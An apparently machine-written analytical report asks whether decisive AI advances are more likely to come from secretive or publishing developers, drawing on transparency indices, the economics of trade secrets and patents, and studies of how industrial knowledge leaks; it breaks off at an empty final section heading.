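# Will decisive AI advances come from secretive or publishing organisations?

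## What counts as a secretive or a publishing AI organisation

AI developers differ in how much they tell outsiders about their work. Some describe the methods behind their best systems in papers and technical reports. Others sell access to a system without revealing how they built it, and companies never release some systems at all. It is therefore unclear how much progress at the frontier of AI (among the most capable systems) goes unpublished, and whether the next decisive advance is more likely to come from an organisation that publishes or one that does not.

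The answer matters most to people who forecast AI from public evidence such as papers, released models and test results. If the leading developers have better methods than those in the literature, these forecasts start from an outdated picture of AI. Publication trends can also mislead forecasters, because a fall in published discoveries could mean that research has slowed or that companies have stopped writing it up. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, lists among the main gaps in the evidence how little the public knows about how companies develop the most advanced models, and particularly about models that companies use only in-house.

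In this report, an organisation is secretive if it withholds the methods behind its best systems, whether or not it sells access to them, and publishing if it discloses those methods in enough detail for a competent rival to reproduce them. The range between the two is wide and includes several important developers.

### How developers build and measure a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Most use an architecture called the transformer, whose attention mechanism lets the model draw on the parts of the input relevant to the word it is processing. Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and its weights are adjusted to reduce its errors. Bengio and colleagues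 say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scores well. A computer can do the scoring in mathematics and programming.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report of June 2026, describes the whole training sequence for one model. The team pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens with about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, trained it on another 3.55 trillion tokens weighted towards science, mathematics and code, and then ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. The reinforcement learning produced separate specialists in scientific reasoning, in programming with tools, and in helpfulness and safety, which the team merged into one model.

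Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for each active parameter (a weight the model uses on that token). MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion at a time, so training on 33.55 trillion tokens comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations before reinforcement learning. Outsiders can do this calculation when a developer discloses size and token count, but have to guess when it discloses neither.

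Better methods or better data yield the same capability from less compute, and this is algorithmic progress. Developers usually gauge it with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model (the product of pretraining alone) predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. Loss falls with compute along a regular curve, which in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the form

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

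where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is a floor that extra compute does not remove. OpenAI fitted the curve to small models, none of which had used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from it.

Microsoft AI uses a curve of the same shape to measure how much compute a design change saves. The team trains a series of models, from small to large, and estimates how much compute the old design would have needed to reach the new design's loss. The efficiency gain is that amount divided by the compute the new design used. In one trial, the team put a sparse layer, in which only a few sub-networks switch on for each token, at every level of the model instead of every second level. The efficiency gain was 0.94 in operations and 0.73 in training time. Both figures are below 1, which means the old design could reach the same loss with fewer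 operations and in less time, and the team kept it.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. If one developer uses 10²⁵ operations and its methods are three times as efficient as its rival's, its model should match one that the rival trained with 3 × 10²⁵. An outsider who sees only how good the two models are cannot tell whether better methods or more compute produced the result, which is much of why secret progress is hard to measure. Some secrets are also less valuable than they seem. Microsoft AI warn that the benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as training compute grows, so a trick that looks valuable in a small experiment may do little at the frontier.

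Loss is a limited public measure because it depends on the test text. OpenAI used its own internal code, so nobody outside could repeat the measurement. Outsiders rely more on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with agreed ways of scoring the answers. A capability index fits a single score to results on many benchmarks, so that models can be compared even if they were not all tested on the same ones. An index can only include models that somebody has tested, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that any single metric can adequately describe systems that excel at hard problems but fail at some easy ones.

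### Four things a developer can withhold

A developer can withhold its methods, meaning the architecture, data preparation and training procedure. An unpublished method is a technique that a company uses but has not described publicly, and the method lag is the time from a method's discovery to when it becomes public knowledge. A developer can also withhold a model's weights, so that customers can send in text and get text back but cannot run, inspect or alter the model themselves. It can withhold the whole model, or not disclose what the model can do. The release lag is the time from a model's first internal use to its public release. A developer can also withhold details of its resources, meaning its chips, training compute, quantity of data and electricity.

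These come apart in practice. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 and reported its scores on more than thirty exams, while disclosing almost nothing about how it had made the model or at what cost. In 2025 the company let the world know that an experimental model had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and did not release the model. (By November 2026 employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared that some unreleased models were too unsafe to release at all, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.)

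The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) does nearly the reverse with its V4 models. Anyone can download the weights, and the accompanying report gives the number of layers, learning rates, batch sizes and token count. The larger model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 10²⁵ operations by the rule of thumb above. DeepSeek is vague about its data, naming broad categories such as web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, so a rival who copied the design would still have to assemble a corpus.

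| Model | Methods | Weights | Existence and capability | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Disclosed | Withheld |
| OpenAI's experimental mathematics model (2025) | Withheld | Withheld | Disclosed in part | Withheld |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Disclosed, except for the data | Released | Disclosed | Model size and token count disclosed |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release weights. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The totals are a rough guide to secrecy about methods, because many indicators cover other things, such as usage data and accountability. A company can explain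 its architecture well and still score badly overall.

Almost all the companies disclose little about the resources they use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the scores, lists training compute and training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Ten of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Figures on energy use would have given outsiders another way to estimate compute.

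### Disclosure from 2017 to 2026

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, which described it in enough detail for anyone to build one. GPT-4, DeepSeek-V4 and MAI-Thinking-1 are all transformers. OpenAI was also fairly open at first. It released the weights of GPT-2 (2019) and disclosed its architecture, which had 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, though *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) criticises the thin documentation of the model's training data.

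OpenAI changed this practice with GPT-4. It confirmed that the model was a transformer, pretrained on public and licensed data and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise on the trade-off between these concerns and transparency.

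Google later moved the same way. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. The embargo makes the method lag at least six months for the papers it covers, and papers that fail the review may never be published.

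The mean transparency score fell 17 points in the same year, to 41, by Stanford CRFM's count. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025. But companies also cooperated less. Of those the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% the year before. By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) relays in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. If they get it, secrecy about methods will also limit what the public can learn about capability.

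The movement has not all been toward secrecy. Microsoft, a large American company with a great deal to protect, published its chip counts, its series of increasingly large test models and even designs it had rejected. DeepSeek went further in one respect by disclosing two remedies for unstable training, even though it could not fully explain why they worked. One of them, anticipatory routing, uses a slightly older copy of the model's weights to choose which sub-networks handle each token. It adds about 20% to training time while active, so the system turns it on only when the loss spikes. A rival who reads the report gains this knowledge without the expensive failures that produce it.

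Academic AI has become much more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, and found that the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. It also estimates that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same period, but this estimate relies on an earlier replication study with only 22 relevant cases, so it deserves less weight than the figures for shared code and data.

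This is not evidence about the frontier. The share of papers with an industry author has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers are documented about as well as academic ones, and Coakley and colleagues suggest this is because companies may now submit mainly work that is academic in character, whose code no longer gives them a competitive advantage. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also reports a decline in industry-funded papers after 2020, and attributes it to a shift towards cheaper and quicker outlets. Some of the missing work has surely gone into technical reports such as DeepSeek's, but we can't tell from conference statistics how much of it was never written up.

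### What would make an advance decisive

A decisive advance is a method or model that gives its holder a large capability lead that rivals cannot quickly close. The transformer was important but not decisive by this standard, because Google gave it to its rivals by publishing it. The large efficiency gains in DeepSeek-V4 are not decisive either, because they are available to anyone who can read the report. At a context of a million tokens, the model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the working memory for earlier text that its predecessor needed.

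"Quickly" has no agreed value. DeepSeek judged that its model trailed the frontier in reasoning by about three to six months, which gives some sense of an ordinary lead. A decisive lead would have to last clearly longer, or be so large that its holder could do something irreversible with it in a few months. It would also have to survive distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward but can spread capabilities even from models whose weights are closed. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so a developer that keeps a model entirely in-house is far better protected than one that keeps its methods secret but sells access to the model.

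A decisive advance could come from a well-known developer that keeps its methods secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the obvious examples. They are widely known to be at the frontier, but outsiders can test only what they release.

A decisive advance could come from an organisation that few people watch. Leading researchers have been leaving large companies to found new ones. Nolan lists several, including Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three colleagues left Google to start in August 2026, and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence in London. Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in its first round, so it is not obscure, but a young firm has no series of past models for a forecaster to extrapolate from. This is less likely because building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and an organisation with that much to spend tends to attract notice.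 An organisation that went unnoticed would need a method that works with far less compute.

A decisive advance could also come from a publishing organisation, such as DeepSeek, the Microsoft team or a university group. Disclosure would give everyone the method, and the lead would last only if rivals lacked the chips or data to use it. The organisation might also stop disclosing once it had found something worth hiding. OpenAI went from releasing GPT-2's weights to withholding GPT-4's size in about four years, and Google went from publishing the transformer to imposing the embargo in eight, so a record of openness is weak evidence that an organisation would publish its most valuable discovery.

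## Why firms keep inventions secret, and why some publish

A firm that makes a discovery can keep it secret, patent it or publish it, and economists treat the firm as choosing the option with the highest expected profit. Secrecy preserves the firm's lead until somebody leaks the method or a rival discovers it independently. A patent lets the firm exclude others from using the invention for a fixed term, in exchange for a public description of it. Publishing gives up the lead, so it makes sense only if the firm gains something else, such as better recruits or more customers.

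### Comparing the profits

Moser (2007), in *Why Don't Inventors Patent?*, models the choice between patenting and secrecy. Her inventor compares the share of profit he would keep under each, and takes out a patent if the extra share it protects is worth more than it costs. Adding publication, and making explicit how long a secret lasts, gives three values to compare:

Secrecy = π / (r + h)

Patent = θπA − C

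Publication = πm + B

Here π is the yearly profit from being the only user of the method, r is the firm's discount rate, and h is the yearly rate at which secrets are lost, so the average secret lasts 1/h years. The risk of losing a secret lowers its value just as a higher discount rate would. For the patent, θ is the share of profit it protects once rivals have designed around it, A is the present value of one dollar a year over the patent's term, and C is the patent's cost. For publication, m is the firm's head start, in years, while rivals learn to use the method, and B is the value of everything else the firm gains by publishing.

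Suppose a training method saves its owner $100 million a year and the discount rate is 10%. If secrets last two and a half years on average, h is 0.4 and secrecy is worth 100/0.5, or $200 million. For a 20-year patent A is about 8.6, so a patent that protects a fifth of the profit and costs $3 million is worth roughly $170 million. If rivals need six months to adopt a published method, publication is worth about $50 million plus B. The firm should therefore keep the method secret unless publishing brings it more than $150 million in other gains. The answer depends heavily on how long secrets last:

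| Average life of a secret | Value of secrecy | Value of the patent | Other gains needed for publication to beat secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | $200 million | $170 million | $150 million |
| 1 year | $91 million | $170 million | $41 million |
| 6 months | $48 million | $170 million | None |

The patent looks good in this table only because it protects a fifth of the profit. A developer cannot see how its rivals train their models, so it would struggle to show that one of them had used its patented method. If the patent protected 5% of the profit it would be worth about $40 million, less than a secret that lasts six months. For training methods, then, the real choice is usually between secrecy and publication, and publication wins when

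B > π × (1/(r + h) − m)

The right-hand side grows in proportion to π, so a firm needs ten times the compensating gains to publish a method worth ten times as much. A famous paper attracts more recruits than a minor one, but probably not ten times as many. We should therefore expect firms to publish their less valuable methods and hold back the best ones, which makes the public literature a biased sample of what they know.

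### Surveys of research managers

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of American manufacturing. The managers used a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective) to rate several ways of protecting new products and, separately, new processes, meaning new ways of making things.

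| Means of protection | Processes | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Secrecy protects processes better than patents do, but the reverse is true for products. Levin and colleagues think this is because a firm can hide a process but wants customers to see what its product does, and rivals can buy the product and take it apart. Managers rated reverse engineering 4.83 as a way to learn about a rival's products and 4.07 as a way to learn about its processes.

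Lead time scored higher than secrecy in both columns, but the two are hard to separate. Managers who rated one highly for processes tended to rate the other highly too, and keeping a method secret is an obvious way to stay ahead.

Patents scored badly mainly because competitors could legally invent around them. They worked best in chemicals and drugs. Drug makers rated product patents at 6.5, while computer makers rated them at 3.4. It is easy to check whether two molecules are identical, but much harder to show that parts of two complex systems do the same work in the same way. AI training methods are much more like those parts than like molecules.

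These scores are managers' opinions on a scale with no fixed reference point, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. The survey also left out firms without publicly traded securities, so it provides little evidence about start-ups. Levin and colleagues suggest that patents may matter more to start-ups, which often lack the sales and service operations that protect a large company.

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh reported a similar survey in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), conducted in 1994 among 1,478 American industrial laboratories. Each laboratory estimated the share of its innovations for which each form of protection had been effective. On average, secrecy had been effective for about half of both product and process innovations, while patents had been effective for about a third of product innovations and less than a quarter of process innovations. Moser notes that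 firms considered patents the most effective protection in only two of 33 industries, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. Secrecy had been the lowest-rated protection for products in the earlier survey, but in 1994 it was roughly level with lead time at the top. The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't say how large the change was, but secrecy had clearly become a more common way to protect products as well as processes.

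### Patented and unpatented inventions at the world's fairs

Patent records cannot show how many inventions went unpatented, so Moser used the catalogues of nineteenth-century world's fairs, which listed inventions whether or not they had patents. At the Crystal Palace exhibition in London in 1851, only 11% of the 6,377 British exhibits and 15% of the 550 American ones had patents.

The cost of patenting does not explain these low figures. Fees for a British patent could reach $37,000 in 2000 dollars, compared with $618 for an American one, yet the Americans patented only slightly more. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser, 2012) extends the data to more than 8,000 exhibits and also finds that differences in patent law had little effect on inventors' decisions.

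The industry mattered far more. British inventors patented 30% of their manufacturing machines and 5% of their chemicals. Americans patented at least 40% of their machines and none of their 32 chemicals. Machines were easy to copy. Isaac Singer reverse-engineered a competitor's sewing machine in 11 days. Dyes were harder. Europeans grew madder, but for centuries they could not match the red that Asian dyers made from it in a process with 30 secret steps.

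Exhibitors could show a product without revealing how they made it. Drewsen & Sons, a Danish firm, exhibited paper glazed by a machine it had built, but not the machine. An AI company that sells a model's answers and withholds its training method does much the same. Some inventors may still have stayed away from the fairs for fear of discovery, in which case the true share of unpatented inventions was even higher.

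Chemical products later became much easier to reverse-engineer. Laboratory analysis improved through the middle of the century, and in 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev published the periodic table, which helped chemists work out what a substance was made of. The share of American chemical exhibits with patents rose from zero in 1851 to 2% in 1876, 16% in 1893 and 18% in 1915. Moser concludes that inventors turned to patents as secrecy became less effective. The samples are small, and 16% in 1893 is only about ten exhibits. Companies' share of American chemical exhibits also rose from 15% to 85% over the same period, which could also explain the increase in patenting if companies were readier to patent than individuals. But patents on dyes also became more common after 1869, which supports Moser's explanation.

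In British manufacturing machinery, 47% of the prize-winning exhibits had patents, compared with 30% of all exhibits. In chemicals, only 8% of the prize-winners had patents. Inventors who could safely rely on secrecy mostly did not patent even their best inventions.

Weak patents do not seem to have discouraged invention either. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser, 2003) compared countries with and without patent laws at the fairs of 1851 and 1876 and found no evidence that the laws raised the overall level of innovation. So there is little reason to think AI developers need patents or publication to make research worthwhile.

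### Why companies publish at all

Researchers want recognition from their peers, so a company can attract better researchers by letting them publish. Published research can also impress investors, customers and regulators. And a company that does its own research is better able to understand and use what universities discover, an ability economists call absorptive capacity.

A company can also gain from publishing a method by selling something that goes with it. If the method becomes a standard, outsiders build tools for it and students learn it, which helps the company whose products already use it. A company may also sell a complementary good, which people want more of when the method spreads. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when a published technique makes more people want to train models. In Levin and colleagues' survey, sales and service scored highest as a way to protect products,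 and a company that is strong in these has less need to keep its technology secret.

In the model of Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, a firm's research makes innovation cheaper for both the firm and its rivals, and the rivals' gains reduce the firm's profits. A firm should therefore do more research when it can use the results itself and less when rivals can use them. They tested this on 3,807 American manufacturing firms between 1980 and 2015 by counting how often patents cited each firm's scientific papers. They treated a citation in the firm's own patent as a sign that it had used the research, and a citation in a competitor's patent as a sign of a spillover.

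Firms had higher stock market values, and went on to publish more, when their own patents cited their papers. The reverse was true when rivals' patents cited them. In estimates designed to remove shared shocks, such as a whole field becoming promising at once, about 0.6 citations by a firm's own patents offset the loss from one citation by a rival's. The laser printer and other inventions close to Xerox's main business repaid its investment in its Palo Alto research centre, at least for a time, though the centre is famous for discoveries that Apple, Microsoft and 3Com exploited.

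Over the period, these firms' publications per dollar of sales fell by about 60%, while patenting showed no clear trend. Patents became more likely to cite corporate science, by about 350% for rivals' patents and about 150% for firms' own. Arora and colleagues calculate that the growth in rivals' use could account for about half of the decline in publications, or up to 40% once they allow for the growth in firms' own use. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not claim that their estimates are causal.

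This result is also hard to apply to AI because the study uses publications to measure research, so a firm that stopped publishing would look the same as one that stopped doing research. Spending data suggest that American companies did move away from research, whose share of the R&D they funded and carried out themselves fell from over 31% in 1985 to about 20% in 2008. But AI developers have not withdrawn from research, and they can respond to spillovers by publishing less while doing as much research as before.

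Secretive firms can also learn from publishing ones without giving anything back. In the same data, firms whose patents cited more of their rivals' papers produced more patents for a given stock of R&D. This may partly reflect firms working in fields that were advancing quickly anyway, but it suggests that when only one of two AI developers publishes, the secretive one can draw on both developers' ideas, an advantage the publisher lacks.

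When a company withholds an AI method that only works at large scale, few universities have the equipment to rediscover it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites earlier research which found that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Universities were in a similar position between the world wars. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, found that American firms then took up basic research in fields where the country's universities lagged behind the scientific frontier. Large firms in concentrated industries were especially likely to do so, because they could keep more of the benefit.

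### Applying the comparison to AI

A training recipe is a process, and secrecy suits it because customers see a model's answers but not the data mixture, the learning schedule or the failed experiments that led to it. Even public weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how its developer prepared the data. A model's capability is more like a product, because a company has to demonstrate it to sell it. Based on the surveys, we would therefore expect companies to advertise what their models can do and hide how they made them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

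AI inventions may become harder to keep secret, as chemical inventions did in the nineteenth century. Distillation already lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities from its outputs, and AI systems that can run experiments could make independent rediscovery much faster. Chemists could turn to patents, but a patent on a training method is hard to enforce. A developer that can't rely on secrecy or patents could publish more, since it would have less to lose. It could also stop selling access to its best models, which would prevent distillation.

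In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected developers to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected them to release such models. Participants thought internal use could speed up a developer's own research, but they also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. A company could also earn revenue by selling a weaker version while keeping the full model for itself. The sample is small, and the answers are predictions about companies' behaviour rather than observations of it.

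Staff mobility favours publication. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, which raises h (the next section covers how fast this happens). Researchers with several job offers can also insist on being allowed to publish, which raises B. Companies can offer higher pay instead, or allow publication after a delay. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo lets researchers publish eventually but keeps the method secret while it is likely to be most valuable.

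Competition may be reducing how much companies publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports some evidence that public AI research declined across the board between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons. The loss could be significant, because corporate papers on generative AI from 2020 to early 2025 averaged 78 citations each. The decline fits the idea that firms publish less when the stakes rise, but it is a weak test. As with the conference papers, some of the missing work may have gone into technical reports, and a count of papers does not measure the value of the missing work. A survey that asked AI managers to rate secrecy against lead time, as Levin and colleagues did in manufacturing, would be more informative.

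Publishing a method that needs tens of thousands of chips mainly helps the few rivals that own as many chips as the publisher, because universities and small companies cannot use it at full scale. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that companies own a growing share of the largest AI computing clusters, so the readers best able to use a frontier method are increasingly the publisher's direct competitors.

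A more efficient training method is also worth more to developers that spend more on compute. A technique that cuts training costs by 10% saves $100 million for a developer that spends $1 billion on training, and $1 million for one that spends $10 million. The largest developers therefore lose the most by publishing, unless they also have the most to gain from selling chips or cloud services.

Secrecy protects less profit for a developer behind the frontier, because the leaders may already have made the same discoveries. Such a developer also has more need of the recruits and customers that publication can bring. DeepSeek, which places its own V4 model behind the frontier, therefore has good commercial reasons to describe its methods, but those reasons would weaken if it took the lead.

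## How knowledge leaks, and how economists measure it

The value of a secret method depends heavily on how long it stays secret, but a firm rarely knows when a rival has learned it. Economists have therefore measured leakage indirectly. They have asked managers how quickly information reaches rivals, traced citations between patents, compared firms' performance with the research spending of others working on similar technologies, and studied laws that made inventors disclose earlier or later.

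These methods measure different events. A rival may hear that a project exists long before it learns how the result works, and may then need years to build its own version. Surveys mostly record when rivals knew something, while citations record when somebody built on it.

### Surveys of managers

Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year. Rivals will therefore usually hear of a three-year project before it is half finished.

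The information travelled with employees who changed jobs, and through engineers' conversations, conferences, suppliers, customers and patent filings. A firm can stop publishing but has much less control over these other channels. In the previous section's model, leaks this fast would make secrecy much less attractive.

But knowing how something works is different from being able to make it. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries for *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the original firm and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation. Even so, rivals copied about 60% of the patented products within four years.

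Suppose a product took three years to develop. An imitator that learned the details a year after launch would need about two more years to copy it, so the original firm would have the market to itself for about three years. This is only a rough guide, because it combines averages from two different samples, and an imitator can start work before it knows all the details. But it shows why a leak within a year need not end a lead within a year. (Copying times for AI are the subject of a later section.)

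Managers can only report the leaks they know about, so they would overestimate how long their secrets last if rivals quietly used what they learned. The figures also come from manufacturers in the 1970s and 1980s, before engineers could send a rival a complete design in seconds.

### Patent citations matched by place

A patent lists earlier patents for related inventions. When one firm's patent cites another's, economists often treat the citation as a sign that knowledge passed between them. It is harder to tell whether knowledge spreads more easily over short distances, because firms in the same industry tend to cluster. Patents from Detroit would often cite other patents from Detroit even if distance made no difference to learning, because many car makers were there.

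Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, dealt with this by matching. For each patent that cited an original patent, they found a control patent that did not cite the original but came from the same technology class and about the same date. They then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the original. To use invented numbers, if 9% of the citing patents and 4% of the controls came from the same city as the original, the estimate of local leakage would be five percentage points.

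"Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations" found that citing patents were more likely than control patents to come from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the patents they cited. The effect was particularly significant for metropolitan areas, and it faded very slowly. The paper found no evidence that basic inventions spread faster than others.

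People can read a patent from anywhere, so the local pattern suggests that they also learn a lot through personal contact. Consistent with this, Breschi and Lissoni found in *Mobility of Skilled Workers and Co-invention Networks* (2009) that much of the effect of distance disappeared once they accounted for inventors who moved between firms and the networks of co-inventors these moves created. Inventors who change jobs usually stay in the same area and take their knowledge to a nearby firm. Several leading AI developers have their main offices in or near San Francisco, where a researcher can change employer without moving house.

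The size of the local effect is uncertain because estimates depend on which patents are chosen as controls. Thompson and Fox-Kean argued in 2005 that patent classes are so broad that a control may involve quite different technology from the patent it is matched with. When they used narrower subclasses, the local effect within the United States largely disappeared. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* repeated the exercise for patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, with several measures of technological closeness, and found local effects that had grown since the 1980s. Local leakage is probably real, but we shouldn't put much weight on any particular estimate of it.

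Economists also use citations to measure how fast knowledge spreads. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) measured the most common gap between a piece of work and the later work that cites it. The gap between firms averaged 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. For science, it averaged three years between universities and between firms and universities.

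These lags are much longer than Mansfield's one year, but the two results are compatible. Mansfield's managers were reporting what rivals knew, whereas a citation appears only after someone has read the earlier work, used it and written up the result. The lags also occur for scientific papers, which are already public, so an organisation that publishes a method may keep some advantage for a while because others need time to build on it.

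Citations are an imperfect record of who learned from whom. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, notes that examiners seem to have added most patent citations until 1992, when applicants became required to disclose related inventions. An examiner cites an earlier patent because the two inventions are similar, and the later inventor may never have heard of it. An inventor can also learn a great deal from a former colleague without citing anything.

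### Spillover pools

Economists can also measure spillovers without individual citations, by testing whether firms do better when others working on similar technology spend more on research. A firm's spillover pool is the sum of those other firms' research spending, weighted by how close each one's technology is to its own. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used such pools to estimate how much of the benefit of research goes to other firms.

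The calculation starts with each firm's patents. If T is the list of shares of a firm's patents that fall in each technology class, the closeness of firms i and j is

closeness(i, j) = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| × |Tⱼ|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two firms' shares class by class and adds up the results. The bottom adjusts for the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. Closeness is 1 if the firms divide their patents between classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no classes in common.

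Suppose firm A has 80% of its patents in chips and 20% in software, and firm B has 60% in chips and 40% in software.

- The top is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.
- The length of A's list is √(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.825, and the length of B's is √(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.721.
- Closeness is 0.56 / (0.825 × 0.721), or about 0.94.

Firm A's spillover pool is then

pool(A) = Σ closeness(A, j) × Gⱼ

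where the sum runs over every other firm j, and Gⱼ is that firm's stock of research, meaning its accumulated past spending on research and development (R&D). If B has a stock of $10 billion, it adds about $9.4 billion to A's pool. A third firm with the same stock but only software patents has a closeness to A of about 0.24, and adds $2.4 billion.

Research by other firms can also harm a firm, because a rival with a better product takes its customers. To separate this harm from the benefit of other firms' knowledge, Bloom and his co-authors calculated a similar pool from firms' sales in each industry. This works because some firms have similar technology but don't compete for customers, while others compete for the same customers with different technology.

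*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) updated the work with data on 1,985 American firms up to 2015. A firm's stock market value tended to be about 3% higher when the pool of research by firms working on similar technologies was 10% larger, and about 0.8% lower when the pool of research by its competitors was 10% larger.

Both studies use their estimates to calculate the social and private returns to research. The social return is the yearly gain in output across all firms from an extra dollar of research stock, and the private return is the yearly gain to the firm that paid for the research.

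| Study | Social return | Private return |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues (2013) | 55.0% | 20.7% |
| Lucking and colleagues (2018) | 57.7% | 13.6% |

The later figures come from short calculations. The median firm in the sample had yearly sales of 2.345 times its research stock. The statistical estimates put the percentage gain in output from 1% more research at 0.015 for the firm itself and 0.231 through other firms' spillover pools, so

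Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

The private return leaves out what other firms learn but adds the business that the firm takes from its competitors. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of the 0.086 loss in competitors' market value comes from lost output, which gives

Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

About three-quarters of the private return in this calculation comes from taking business from competitors. Firms therefore have a strong motive to keep their research secret from their closest competitors, even though most of its total benefit comes from what other firms learn from it.

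The social return stayed at roughly 60% from 1985 to 2015, apart from a dip in the late 1990s. The surveys in the previous section showed that firms relied heavily on secrecy during those years, yet a great deal of knowledge still leaked. But the gain was spread over many firms, so we can't conclude that any one competitor learned enough to catch up.

Some of the correlation could arise without firms learning from each other, because when a technology becomes promising, every firm in the area may spend more on research and also become more valuable. Both studies address this by using changes in tax incentives for research, which alter spending for reasons unrelated to a technology's prospects. In the later study, this cut the estimated effect on market value by two-thirds but left the effect on productivity about as large as before. The social return depends on the productivity estimate,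 so the conclusion that research has large social benefits looks fairly robust. The calculation of returns assumes, wrongly, that all firms are the same size and have the same links to others. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms produce lower social returns, because they tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use their discoveries.

The main weakness for comparing secretive and publishing organisations is that the pool counts a dollar of research the same whether the firm published the results or kept them secret, so the estimates average the leakage from both kinds of firm. The data also cover only publicly traded firms with at least one patent. A private AI company would be missing from the sample, however much its rivals had learned from it.

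### Wartime secrecy orders

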